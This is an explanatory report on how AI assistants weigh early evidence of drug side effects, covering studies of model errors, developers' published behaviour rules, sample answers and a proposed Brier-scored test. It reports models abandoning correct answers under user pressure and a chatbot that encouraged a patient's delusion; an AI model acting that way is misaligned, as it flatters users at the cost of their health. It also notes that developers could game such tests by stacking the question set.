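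*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mistake with scientific papers. A single trial often produces several papers, and a second paper from the same trial does not independently confirm the first. In one example, the model read the main report of STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab, and then either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE.

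When the researchers asked GPT-5.5, a model from 2026, whether ARISE or the second STRIVE paper was independent, it chose ARISE all ten times. But when they asked it in a separate conversation to combine the evidence, it marked the second STRIVE paper as independent support all five times. The same thing happened with two other treatments. The model could recognise the connection between the STRIVE papers but did not take it into account when combining the evidence.

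In the previous section's example of a challenge to a consensus, an assistant that counted two papers from one trial as two trials would raise the chance that the challenge is right from 1% to 72%, when it should raise it only to about 14%.

The fix may be simple. Krishna and colleagues labelled each paper with its trial and told GPT-5.5 to group the papers by trial. In each of two further examples, this reduced the error from four runs in five to none. But the study was very small. Repeating a prompt five times shows that the answer is stable but doesn't establish that the error is common, and the smaller models gave mixed results.

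Some developers hope to make medical AI more reliable by having several AI agents play different specialists and discuss a case. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined 14,400 cases from six such systems in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*. The systems ran on models that included DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, both from late 2025. In 98% of cases, agents repeated their first opinions instead of going back to the evidence. In 29%, the final decision gave undue weight to an agent's assigned role, and in 5%, a wrong majority overrode a correct minority.

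These rates are approximate, because another AI system did the auditing, and human experts rejected 48 of the 200 flagged failures in a validation sample. But the finding fits the previous section's point about agreement. Agents that share an underlying model are like the 101 doctors who copied from one textbook, so when an assistant tells a patient that "all five specialists agree," the five may be repeating a single opinion.

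### Answering too early

*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether models can tell when they have enough evidence. The researchers split 1,050 published case reports into single observations, about 26 per case, and showed them one at a time to nine models from 2025 and 2026, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.6. After each observation, the model could wait or choose one of ten diagnoses.

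The smallest model tested, Qwen3-8B, answered before it had enough evidence in 99% of cases. Larger and newer models did this less often, but many kept waiting after the evidence was sufficient. Results got worse when the models reasoned at length before each decision. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered too early in 25% of cases without this reasoning and in 97% with it, and the accuracy of its answers fell from 71% to 29%.

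The order of the evidence also mattered. When Feng and colleagues rearranged the early observations, the outcome changed in 29% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. Under Bayes' rule, order shouldn't matter, because the rule multiplies likelihood ratios and a product is the same in any order. Some of the changes happened because models answered early, since a model that stops after five observations will have seen a different five. But the models often gave different answers even when they had waited for all the necessary evidence in both orders. An assistant might therefore give the woman with irregular periods one answer if its search returned the forum threads first and another if it returned the official page first.

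Two features of the study limit how far its findings apply to early signals. First, three AI models, not doctors, decided when the evidence in each case became sufficient, though people with medical training helped check the cases. Second, every case had a confirmed diagnosis that later observations would reveal. With a new side effect, the decisive study may be years away, so an assistant has to say something useful in the meantime.

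### Outdated guidance

The closest thing to a test of whether AI assistants repeat an old consensus is a test for outdated knowledge. Vladika and colleagues collected 512 medical questions whose answers had changed as researchers published new systematic reviews. All eight models they tested, none newer than 2025, matched the older answers better than the latest ones.

Those models might have done better if they had been given the new evidence, as the models that Zeng and colleagues studied were. As the first section mentioned, even GPT-5.6 Sol fully applied only 77.9% of the guideline changes it was shown. But reliance on old advice seems to explain little of the shortfall. The researchers analysed the errors of Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025. It did not fully apply 41.5% of the changes, but only 5.9% of its answers contained outdated content. More often, it left out a condition or gave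 a recommendation the wrong strength. Many such errors are harmless. Two clinicians reviewed 144 incomplete answers and judged only 61 to be clinically wrong.

Answers kept outdated content most often when a guideline had changed the strength or certainty of its advice (10.7% of answers, compared with 3.0% when it had added new advice). This suggests that models may handle early signals poorly, because the certainty of those signals changes repeatedly. For example, a model would understate the evidence linking semaglutide to the eye condition NAION if it had learned the link as a single study's finding and only partly learned the later evidence.

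However, both tests treat the newest review or guideline as correct. An assistant that always repeated the latest official text would get a perfect score on Zeng and colleagues' test. The same assistant would have advised parents to keep peanuts from high-risk infants until the official advice changed.

### Pressure from users

People who ask about a suspected side effect often argue with the answer. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) measured how often models then abandon a correct answer. They tested five open models from 2024 and 2025 on 500 medical questions, each paired with a plausible false claim that a physician had checked. The user made the claim either in the first question or after the model had answered correctly, and offered no evidence, one invented article, or invented guidelines. The table shows how often the models accepted the false claim.

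| Support for the false claim | Claim in the first question | Claim after a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 8.7% |
| One invented article | 2.5% | 6.6% |
| Invented guidelines | 3.1% | 5.7% |

The rates varied widely between models. After answering correctly, GPT-OSS-120B gave in to the user 0.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B did so 14% of the time. (GPT-OSS-120B also graded all the answers, but its grades agreed closely with those of human raters.) The models were more likely to give in to users who said they were physicians (9.0%) than to laypeople (5.1%).

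In the right-hand column, bare insistence swayed the models more than insistence with a source. This is odd, because people insist on both true and false claims, so insistence alone is almost no evidence. Judging by the models' reasoning, this may be because they examined the invented sources more closely when they had already given an answer. Because all the sources were fake, we can't tell from this experiment whether the models would have been equally suspicious of a real one.

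The claims in Ping and colleagues' experiment were also all false, so a model that never changed its answer would have had a perfect score. That is the right standard for settled questions, but someone who disputes an answer about a new drug may have information the model lacks, and the experiment included no such case. An obstetrician who told an assistant in 1961 that several patients on thalidomide had given birth to babies with the same rare malformation would have deserved a different response from someone who only repeated that the drug was dangerous.

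### Grading against the consensus

A study published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026 found that about half of five chatbots' answers to health questions were problematic. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the researchers put 50 questions to each chatbot (ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok) in February 2025. The models were therefore more than a year old when the study appeared. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that experts rated 30% of answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition.

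The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. More importantly for early signals, they took the scientific consensus as correct in the questions with fixed answers, and the graders paid particular attention to "false balance", which means presenting unscientific claims as equal to scientific ones. This is a fair way to grade an answer about whether the MMR vaccine causes autism. In 1984, however, it could have penalised a chatbot for saying that the bacterial theory of ulcers was plausible and needed a trial. The study therefore can't detect an assistant that wrongly dismisses an early signal.

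No published test seems to directly measure how often assistants wrongly dismiss early evidence. Existing tests mostly measure the opposite error, accepting false claims, and a model could improve its scores on several of them just by becoming more dismissive. An assistant that rejected every unofficial claim would have rejected every false claim in Omar and colleagues' study and would never have given in to Ping and colleagues' simulated users. But in August 2024, it would also have told patients that semaglutide had nothing to do with their sudden loss of vision.

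## What an assistant should say about an early signal

An assistant can answer a question about an early signal in roughly three ways. It can repeat what the responsible agency says, describe the evidence and who believes what without taking a side, or give its own estimate of how likely the suspicion is to be true. The third is best, provided the estimate starts from the agencies' findings and the assistant explains its reasoning.

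### Repeating the official view

Critics of health agencies tend to underestimate the case for repeating the official view. Regulators can read the written account of each case, which the public FDA database omits, and they can demand data from manufacturers. As the previous section described, assistants have counted one trial as two and changed their diagnosis when the same observations came in a different order. A patient is better off relying on EMA's judgment if it is more reliable than the assistant's.

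Agencies often have no official view of an early signal for an assistant to repeat. Eleven months passed between the first published study linking semaglutide to NAION and EMA's conclusion that the link was real. During that time, an assistant confined to official conclusions could have told a patient only that the condition wasn't a listed side effect. The woman with irregular periods would get the same answer today. Agencies also contradict one another. In early 2026, the FDA was removing a warning about suicidal thoughts from some GLP-1 drugs just after Australia had extended one to the whole class.

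An agency can also change its position for reasons that have little to do with evidence.

### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

For years, the CDC said on its website that vaccines do not cause autism. In November 2025, it rewrote the page to say that this claim was not based on evidence, because studies had not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism. It kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", but added an asterisk and explained that the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate's health committee. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes the change as a shift from reflecting the scientific consensus to highlighting uncertainty.

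The consensus did not change. No large new study had found a link, and the Danish studies of the MMR vaccine were as strong as they had been the week before. As an earlier section showed, "has not been ruled out" is true of every suspected side effect, so the sentence alone is not evidence that a side effect is real.

An agency's change of position can still be evidence if the agency is more likely to adopt the new view when that view is true. But in this case Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, told the *New York Times* that he had ordered the change himself, and he had questioned the safety of vaccines for many years before taking office. His views explain the new wording at least as well as any scientific finding would, so the change is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

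Researchers have studied the MMR vaccine far more thoroughly than some others, which is the new page's one fair point, so an assistant should say which vaccine a study concerned. But gaps in the research don't make a link likely when nothing else points to one.

An assistant that only repeated the official view would have reversed its answer overnight without any new data, and would have started giving parents in Chicago a different answer from parents in London. Agencies' statements still usually deserve weight because they usually follow the evidence, but when a statement changes, the assistant should check whether any evidence changed with it.

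### Describing the evidence without a verdict

In the second approach, the assistant leaves the conclusion to the user, treating people as capable of judging for themselves. This works well when good studies conflict. In January 2025, for example, the studies of semaglutide and NAION were evenly split, so a verdict from the assistant would have added little.

Reporting each side's position without judging between them works less well when some of the evidence is much stronger than the rest. "Most scientists see no link between vaccines and autism, but the CDC says one has not been ruled out" accurately describes each side's position, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the question is open. The assistant also has to choose which reports to mention and in what order, and those choices push the user towards a conclusion that the assistant never states or defends.

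Most patients also can't weigh the evidence themselves. Telling the woman with irregular periods that a dozen people online describe her symptom and that the official page omits it would only repeat what she knew when she asked. She doesn't know roughly how many such posts would appear if the drug had no effect on periods. If she then asks what the assistant thinks, another list of viewpoints would be evasive.

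### Giving an estimate

An assistant can answer the user's question by estimating the probability that an early signal is real. The estimate can combine a case report, a plausible mechanism and an inconclusive trial, and the user can compare it with the threshold for acting. Such estimates can also be checked, because if an assistant gives many suspicions a one-in-five chance, about a fifth of them should eventually prove correct.

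The main objection to stating an estimate is that the assistant may be bad at estimating. The models that accepted trials of mustard gas left out the prior odds, and a number from such a model would look more scientific than it was. That danger is real, but withholding the estimate doesn't remove it. A model that misjudges the background rate will also misjudge which studies are worth describing, and the user will have no way to notice. If the assistant writes "I assumed that about 1 in 100 women would notice this anyway", a doctor who knows the figure is too low can correct it.

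Because its own judgment is fallible, an assistant should normally start from the conclusion of the agencies or the consensus and depart from it only for a reason it can name. It has good reason to depart if the agency has not examined the question, if important evidence has appeared since the agency's last statement, or if agencies with much the same data disagree. It also has good reason if an agency has said only that an effect is unproven, which leaves open how likely the effect is, or if the consensus shows the signs of fragility described in an earlier section, such as resting on expert opinion alone. A user's insistence is not a good reason, and neither is a general feeling that experts have been wrong before.

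### One answer for millions of people

Suppose a million people ask about the same side effect, and any one adviser has a 10% chance of misleading them. If each person asks a different doctor and the doctors judge independently, about 100,000 people will be misled. If everyone asks the same assistant, the average is also 100,000, but there is a 90% chance that nobody is misled and a 10% chance that everybody is.

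A shared mistake is still worse because it is harder to discover. A patient who doubts one doctor can ask another, but asking the assistant again will probably produce the same mistake. People often give this as a reason for assistants to withhold their own estimates. But an assistant that repeats official statements also gives everyone the same answer. In March 2020, it would have told millions of people that COVID-19 was not airborne. Giving so many people the same answer is a reason to show what the answer is based on, whether it is an estimate or an official statement, and to correct it quickly if it is wrong.

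Planted reports are a particular threat to an assistant that thinks for itself. A company could invent complaints about a rival's drug, or a campaigner could post the same story under fifty names. If the assistant treated the fifty posts as independent and gave each a likelihood ratio of 1.5, it would multiply the odds that the claim is true by more than 600 million.

An assistant should consider how likely the whole batch of posts would be if the drug didn't cause the side effect. Suppose such a batch would appear half the time if the side effect were real, and 5% of the time if it weren't, because somebody made the stories up or copied them. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5/0.05, or 10, which raises a prior probability of 1% to about 9%. Another fifty posts that the same person could have invented just as easily would hardly raise it further. To go higher, the assistant needs evidence that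 is hard to fake, such as a named doctor's report with laboratory results or a regulator's review of the cases.

Official statements are much harder to fake than forum posts, which is a good reason to give them more weight. But the CDC's page shows that whoever runs an agency can change every answer that depends on it.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules

Two of the largest developers publish documents that describe how their assistants should behave, and both bear on early signals.

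Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its assistant, Claude. They ask that Claude have "calibrated uncertainty" and follow the evidence "even if this is in tension with" the stated view of a health agency or another official body. They also want Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. They count deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy as "epistemic cowardice", a breach of honesty.

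This comes close to the third approach, but it isn't permission to be contrarian. The clause concerns official bodies, whose positions can differ from the scientific consensus, and a well-calibrated answer often agrees with both. Because Claude talks with so many people at once, Askell and colleagues also want it to be wary of promoting its own views and to favour answers that help people weigh evidence themselves. They leave Claude to judge how to reconcile this with frankness. An answer that gives an estimate and explains the reasoning behind it would satisfy both aims.

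Another of their rules is that Claude should not create false impressions through "technically true statements" or selective emphasis. Claude would break this rule by saying "there is no evidence that the drug affects periods" if nobody had looked, or by saying "a link between vaccines and autism has not been ruled out" without mentioning the studies that looked for one.

In the 27 October edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to take facts from reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. When there are several views, a model should give each attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence usually go together, but they can differ for an early signal. In 1984, few doctors accepted the bacterial theory of ulcers, although the evidence for it was already respectable.

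The same edition tells models to mention uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does, especially if a wrong answer could cause serious harm. It ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

This ranking suits questions whose answers somebody can look up. If an assistant confidently answers "no" to a hundred suspicions that each have a 17% chance of being true, it will get the best outcome about 83 times and the worst about 17 times, and the ranking doesn't show how many of the best outcomes make up for one of the worst. "Probably not, but there is about a one-in-six chance" would be accurate all hundred times, but it would count as a hedge.

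By default, OpenAI's models should also express doubt in ordinary phrases such as "I think" or "it might be", and give percentages only when someone asks for them. That makes for pleasant conversation, but "it might be" can mean a probability of 5% or 60%, and the difference matters to a patient deciding whether to see a doctor.

One of OpenAI's examples is a better guide to early signals than the ranking, although it concerns business. A user asks why one company wants to buy another. The approved answer mentions reports of the first company's interest, suggests possible reasons and adds that neither company has confirmed anything. OpenAI rejects an answer that states a motive as fact and another that dismisses the matter as speculation because there has been no official statement. An assistant could follow the pattern of the approved answer when asked about a suspected side effect.

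OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since. In August 2026 it clarified how models should deal with false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. This matters when a user asks why a drug causes a symptom before anyone has established that it does. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the newest edition on 29 October 2026, reorganised around five values. One is honesty, which includes being truthful about the model's own uncertainty, and the revision also changed some default behaviours, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new edition with an older one and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult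 cases.

Models don't always follow these documents. OpenAI found that GPT-4o complied with the Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and GPT-5.4 Thinking (March 2026) 87%. Those figures cover the whole Spec, including tone, so a model could score well overall and still handle uncertainty badly.

### How wording changes what people believe

An assistant that reports uncertainty honestly might still frighten people. Böhm and colleagues (2026), in *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines*, tested this with two versions of the CDC's text on vaccines and autism. They divided nearly 3,000 American adults into three groups. One read the earlier version, which stated that the two are not linked, another read the newer version, which emphasised that a link could not be ruled out, and the third was a control group.

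The University of Copenhagen reports that people who read the newer version judged vaccines to be riskier and were less willing to get vaccinated. They also trusted the CDC less and were more inclined to accept conspiracy theories and the selective use of research. So appearing more open about uncertainty didn't earn the agency trust. The experiment measured what people said they would do, and some may behave differently when a doctor offers them a vaccine.

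The researchers reject the conclusion that assistants should avoid mentioning uncertainty. One of them, Lau Lilleholt Harpviken, objects to doubt that is "out of proportion to the evidence". The team wants health agencies to document changes of wording openly, match them to the evidence and test them on readers where possible.

In two experiments reported in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19* (2021), Schneider, Freeman and colleagues showed about 2,000 Americans a graphic about whether eye protection reduces the spread of the virus. The evidence that it does was weak. Some versions of the graphic described the quality of the evidence as high, some as low, and some didn't mention it. People who read that it was low trusted the information less and thought eye protection less effective, though the differences were small.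 People who read nothing about quality responded much like those who read that it was high.

Readers seem to assume that evidence is good when an assistant doesn't mention its quality. So an assistant that tells the woman only that "users report menstrual changes with this drug" will probably leave her too confident that the drug is the cause.

Expressing uncertainty made people less confident in both sets of experiments. This was reasonable for eye protection, where the evidence was poor, but the new wording about vaccines and autism moved people away from what large studies had found. The right amount of uncertainty therefore depends on the evidence behind a claim, and a fall in trust or willingness to act isn't enough to show that the wording was wrong. A better measure is how closely readers' beliefs match the evidence afterward.

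Numbers may also do less damage to trust than vague warnings. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues found that giving a numerical range around a figure reduced trust only slightly, while saying in words that the figure might be higher or lower reduced it more. This gives no support to the idea that people can't cope with numbers, but the study tested facts such as unemployment figures, so the result may not carry over to a frightened patient asking about a drug.

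### What a good answer contains

A full answer about an early signal has seven parts. The order can vary, but most people will want the conclusion and the advice first.

1. What people reported and who they are. Five patients whom specialists examined are different from five anonymous posts.
2. How many such cases chance would produce. If nobody knows the background rate, the assistant can at least say whether the symptom is common or rare.
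3. Who has looked for the effect and how well. This should replace "no evidence", and it is the place to give the official position, with the reason for any disagreement.
4. A rough probability. Whether a drug can cause a symptom and whether it caused this person's symptom are separate questions, and the answers may differ widely.
5. What to do now. Cheap precautions are often worthwhile at a low probability, while stopping an important medicine rarely is.
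6. Where to report the case. In the United States this is the FDA's MedWatch programme, and in Britain the Yellow Card scheme. People can report a suspicion without being sure of it.
7. The date of the information, because an answer that was right in January may be wrong by June.

An assistant should say far less about a settled question than about an early signal. If it answered a question about vaccines and autism with seven careful paragraphs, the length and care alone would suggest that there is something to worry about.

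### A settled question

A parent asks whether vaccines cause autism, having just read the CDC's revised page. A good answer could be as short as this:

> No, researchers have looked for a link in very large studies and haven't found one. The best evidence concerns the MMR vaccine. A study of 657,461 children in Denmark found no more autism among vaccinated children than among unvaccinated children, and its results are consistent with an increase of about 2% at most. The CDC changed its website in November 2025 to say that a link has not been ruled out, but no new study had found one. It's impossible to rule out every tiny effect, so you could say the same about any vaccine and any illness. If something about your child's development worries you, it's a good idea to ask for an assessment now. Delaying the MMR vaccine won't protect your child from autism, and it will leave them unprotected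 against measles.

The answer begins with "No" because the remaining doubt is too small to affect any decision, even though no study can bring the probability to exactly zero. It mentions the CDC page because the parent has seen it, and an assistant that ignored it would seem uninformed or evasive. For a parent who had never heard of the page, the first and last paragraphs would be enough.

### An open question about a drug

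Suppose the woman with irregular periods takes tirzepatide to lose weight, and her assistant's search finds only the official page, some forum threads and Sehgal and colleagues' study of Reddit posts.

> It might be, but nobody has shown that yet. I suggest taking a pregnancy test first, even if you use the pill, because tirzepatide can make contraceptive pills less effective. In a 2026 study of Reddit posts, nearly 4% of the people who described side effects from semaglutide or tirzepatide mentioned reproductive symptoms, mostly changes in their periods. No doctor examined them, and irregular periods are common, so many of these cases would have happened anyway. When I searched on 5 December 2026, the official page didn't list the effect, but I found no study that compared women on the drug with similar women who weren't taking it. Losing weight can also disturb periods. My rough guess is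 an even chance that the drug or the weight loss is involved in your case, and about a one-in-five chance that the drug affects the cycle directly. One good study could change both figures a lot. I wouldn't stop the drug for this reason alone, but I'd see a doctor if you miss three periods in a row or the bleeding is unusually heavy. You can report this to MedWatch even if you aren't sure of the cause.

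The two probabilities are judgments, and another careful assistant might have said one in three where this one says one in two. The advice would be the same, because a pregnancy test is worth taking at either probability. Nobody has the evidence to support an answer as low as 2% or as high as 95%.

The assistant reports that the official page doesn't mention menstrual changes and explains why that omission is weak evidence. If an agency had studied menstrual changes in 100,000 women and found no increase, the assistant should have started with that study and given a much lower figure.

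Inviting the woman to report her symptom also has a drawback. If an assistant does the same for thousands of users, reports will rise whether or not the drug is responsible. Regulators could allow for this by asking people whether an assistant suggested the link. The reports would still be worth having because investigators can follow them up, unlike anonymous posts.

### A question about the assistant's own maker

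In 2025, doctors and journalists described people who had developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. Because such conversations might cause psychosis, a loss of touch with reality, the companies that make assistants are in the position of a drug manufacturer whose product is suspected of causing harm. Many people will also ask these assistants about the risk.

*"You're Not Crazy"* (2025), by Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, describes one of the more informative cases, that of a 26-year-old woman who had never been psychotic and came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Unlike the doctors in the bromide case, hers could read the conversations, and they found that the chatbot had encouraged the belief. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication. Three months later she was still using chatbots intensively, and the psychosis returned.

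The relapse resembles a positive rechallenge, but by then she had stopped her antipsychotic and resumed a prescription stimulant, and either change could explain it. She had also been short of sleep before the first episode. The conversations are strong evidence that the chatbot reinforced her delusion, but much weaker evidence that she would have stayed well without it.

Counting reported cases of psychosis doesn't help much in judging whether chatbots cause it, because so many people use them. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, and 25 in 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year. About 25,000 users would fall ill each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and many of them would talk to it about their illness. A few hundred press stories are therefore compatible with a large effect or with none.

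OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure includes people who were already ill. The illness may also cause the heavy use, since someone who is becoming manic may stay up all night talking to a chatbot. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the records of tens of thousands of Danish psychiatric patients and found a few dozen whose chatbot use seemed to have done harm, in some cases by feeding delusions. The study had no comparison group, so it also can't show how those patients would have fared without chatbots.

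On 27 October 2025, without waiting for that comparison, OpenAI extended the Model Spec's guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania, according to its release notes. Under the new guidance, models should acknowledge a distressed user's feelings without reinforcing beliefs that have no basis. This precaution was reasonable even if the chance that chatbots cause psychosis is low, because declining to endorse a delusion does little harm if they don't. The change is therefore not an admission that they do.

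The published rules point the right way on conflicts of interest. Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to privilege Anthropic's interests when it decides how to help people, and OpenAI gives a refusal to criticise the company as an example of a wrong answer. Users can't see whether training achieved this. An assistant should therefore disclose the interest and make its answer easy to check elsewhere. If its search finds no study that compares chatbot users with similar people who don't use them, it could say:

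> The company that made me sells chatbots and has a stake in this answer, so it's worth checking with a doctor or another independent source. Chatbots probably can make delusions worse in some people. Doctors have read conversations in which a chatbot agreed with a patient's delusions. It's much less clear whether chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Thousands of users would become ill each year by coincidence, and people who are becoming ill may use chatbots more. When I searched on 5 December 2026, I found no study that separates these explanations, so I can't give you a useful figure for the risk. If you or someone you know is hardly sleeping, or believes that a chatbot is revealing secrets or giving them a mission, the conversations should stop and that person needs medical help today. If anyone could be in danger, you should call the emergency services.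 A copy of the conversations may help the doctor.

This answer gives no number for the risk, because nobody knows how many of the cases are coincidental, but it does state a conclusion about the part of the question that can be answered from the conversations. The medical advice doesn't depend on the size of the risk, since sudden delusions need urgent treatment whatever caused them.

An assistant could also exaggerate its maker's faults to look independent. Anyone can check for bias for or against the maker by asking the same question about a rival company's chatbot. If the evidence is the same, the two answers should differ only in the sentence that discloses the assistant's conflict of interest.

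## How to test an assistant on early signals

Most of the tests described so far use only false claims, so an assistant can do well on them by rejecting every unofficial claim. A fairer test would mix suspicions that later proved right with ones that didn't, and give the assistant only the evidence available at the time.

### Building the test

The two suspected side effects of semaglutide would make a good pair of test questions, because European regulators later accepted the link with the eye condition NAION but not the one with suicidal thoughts. An assistant that dismisses every early signal, or believes every one, would get one of the two questions wrong.

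A full test needs a hundred or more such questions. Testers could build one like this:

1. Collect suspicions by the date on which somebody raised them, whatever became of them later. The FDA publishes lists of potential signals from its reporting database, such as the one for January to March 2022, and a tester could take every entry on a list. Testers who choose from memory will pick thalidomide and forget the suspicions that came to nothing.
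2. Gather the evidence available on a stated date, including case reports, studies, numbers of reports and official statements. Give the assistant these documents and turn off its web search.
3. Ask specialists who haven't seen the assistant's answers whether later research confirmed each suspicion, refuted it or left it open. "Refuted" should mean that an adequate study ruled out an effect above a stated size, which is stricter than EMA's use of the word.
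4. Ask the assistant how probable it is that the drug can cause the effect. In a separate conversation, ask about the drug as a worried patient would.
5. Score the probability against the outcome, and the answer to the patient against a list of criteria.
6. Ask again with evidence from later dates. For NAION, the dates could be August 2024, after the first study, January 2025, when the studies conflicted, and June 2025, when EMA reached its conclusion.

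The tester asks the assistant for both a probability and an answer to the patient, because the two can be inconsistent. An assistant might put the chance of a link at one in five, then tell the patient that there is no link.

Many suspicions are never confirmed or refuted. Loke and colleagues followed up 63 case reports and found that nobody had evaluated 52 of them. Testers can't score the probability an assistant gives for an unresolved suspicion, but they can still grade its answer to the patient. They should also report how many suspicions they left out of the probability scoring.

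### Reference sets

Drug-safety researchers already score detection methods against reference sets, which are lists of suspected drug effects whose true status is known. Testers could borrow questions from these sets, but would have to correct or add to them.

One of the most cited reference sets comes from the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP). *Defining a reference set to support methodological research in drug safety* (Ryan, Schuemie and colleagues, 2013) describes its 399 pairs, each matching a drug with acute liver injury, acute kidney injury, heart attack or bleeding in the upper gut. The set lists 165 pairs as real effects and 234 as unrelated.

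For liver injury and heart attack, most of the pairs listed as real were supported only by published case reports. Hauben, Aronson and Ferner (2016), in *Evidence of Misclassification of Drug-Event Associations Classified as Gold Standard 'Negative Controls'*, found that OMOP treated such reports inconsistently, because a pair supported only by case reports counts as real if a particular textbook cites them and as unrelated if it doesn't. They examined 233 of the pairs listed as unrelated and judged 40 (17%) wrong or possibly wrong. Of those, 21 broke OMOP's own rules, and for the other 19 they found case reports or observational evidence of a link. Some of the 19 may still be unrelated, since a case report seldom proves a link, but an assistant that sensibly gave such reports some weight could be marked down for it.

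OMOP was also designed for effects that were already well known. In *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*, Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues (2014) built a reference set with dates. They started with 975 safety changes to American drug labels in 2013 and kept those that were new and clear enough to test, which left 62 real effects. For comparison, they paired the same drugs and side effects at random and kept 75 pairs that the labels didn't mention.

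Harpaz and colleagues warn that the FDA may have begun investigating an effect up to two years before it changed a label, so evidence from just before the change may be well past the early stage. The FDA also adds an effect to a label when there is reasonable evidence for it, without waiting for proof, so a drug may not cause every effect on its label.

The random pairs are a bigger problem for testing an assistant, because nobody had ever suspected most of them. By 2013, the MEDLINE index included articles linking the drug to the effect for 33 of the 62 real effects, but for only six of the 75 random pairs. An assistant could therefore score well by checking whether anyone had written about a pair. Starting every question from a genuine suspicion would prevent this.

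Using random pairs also means taking a lack of evidence for a link as a sign that there is none. In *Method Validity*, Schuemie acknowledges that this assumption is weak for a completely new drug.

A much larger set of dated side effects appeared in March 2026. Kefala, Painter and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset*, used a language model to extract side effects from the official European documents for 1,479 medicines, and recorded when each one was added. Regulators had added 28,289 of the 110,823 entries after approving the medicine. These later entries could supply suspicions that proved right, or at least convinced regulators. But the set lists only accepted effects, so testers would have to find refuted suspicions elsewhere, for example in the records of EMA's safety committee.

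### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the suspicion was true and 0 if it was false:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and an assistant that is certain and wrong every time scores 1.

Suppose a test has 100 suspicions, of which 20 are true. An assistant that always answers 2% gets a Brier score of (20 × 0.98² + 80 × 0.02²)/100, or 0.192. The table compares this assistant with three others. Simple accuracy counts any answer of 50% or more as a "yes". The last column shows the Brier scores if only five of the 100 suspicions are true.

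| Assistant's answers | Right by simple accuracy (20 true) | Brier score (20 true) | Brier score (5 true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2% | 80 | 0.192 | 0.048 |
| Always 90% | 20 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Always the base rate (20% or 5%) | 80 | 0.16 | 0.048 |
| 60% for the true ones, 10% for the false ones | 100 | 0.04 | 0.018 |

The assistant that always answers 2% gets a respectable-looking 80 out of 100 on simple accuracy, although it would reassure every patient, including those whose drug was harming them. Its Brier score is worse than that of an assistant that always answers with the base rate, the share of suspicions in the test that are true.

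Testers must report the share of true suspicions because the scores depend heavily on it. With five true suspicions instead of 20, an assistant that always answers 2% scores 0.048, almost as good as the 0.04 that the best assistant earned on the original test. A developer could therefore make a dismissive assistant look excellent by filling the test with false suspicions, or make an alarmist one look good by filling it with true ones.

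One remedy is to report how much better the assistant scores than it would by always answering the base rate. With 20 true suspicions, always answering the base rate scores 0.16 and the best assistant scores 0.04, an improvement of 75%. The assistant that always answers 2% no longer looks good on either test, since it does 20% worse than the base rate with 20 true suspicions and about 2% worse with five.

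A realistic test set for statistical alerts would have about one true suspicion in six. In *Semantic Similarity‐Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events*, Haguinet, Painter and colleagues (2026) compared alerts for 69 new drugs with later changes to American labels. Of the alerts based on the information component, the measure described in the section on safety signals, 16.1% were for effects that later appeared on the label. In the OMOP set, 41% of the pairs are real, as are 45% in Harpaz and colleagues' set. An assistant accustomed to those sets might expect far too many suspicions to be true.

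Wrong labels distort the score too. Suppose 14 of the 80 suspicions labeled false are actually true, which is close to the error rate Hauben and colleagues reported. If the best assistant correctly gives each of them a 60% probability of being true, it would score 0.089 with the faulty labels and 0.061 with corrected ones.

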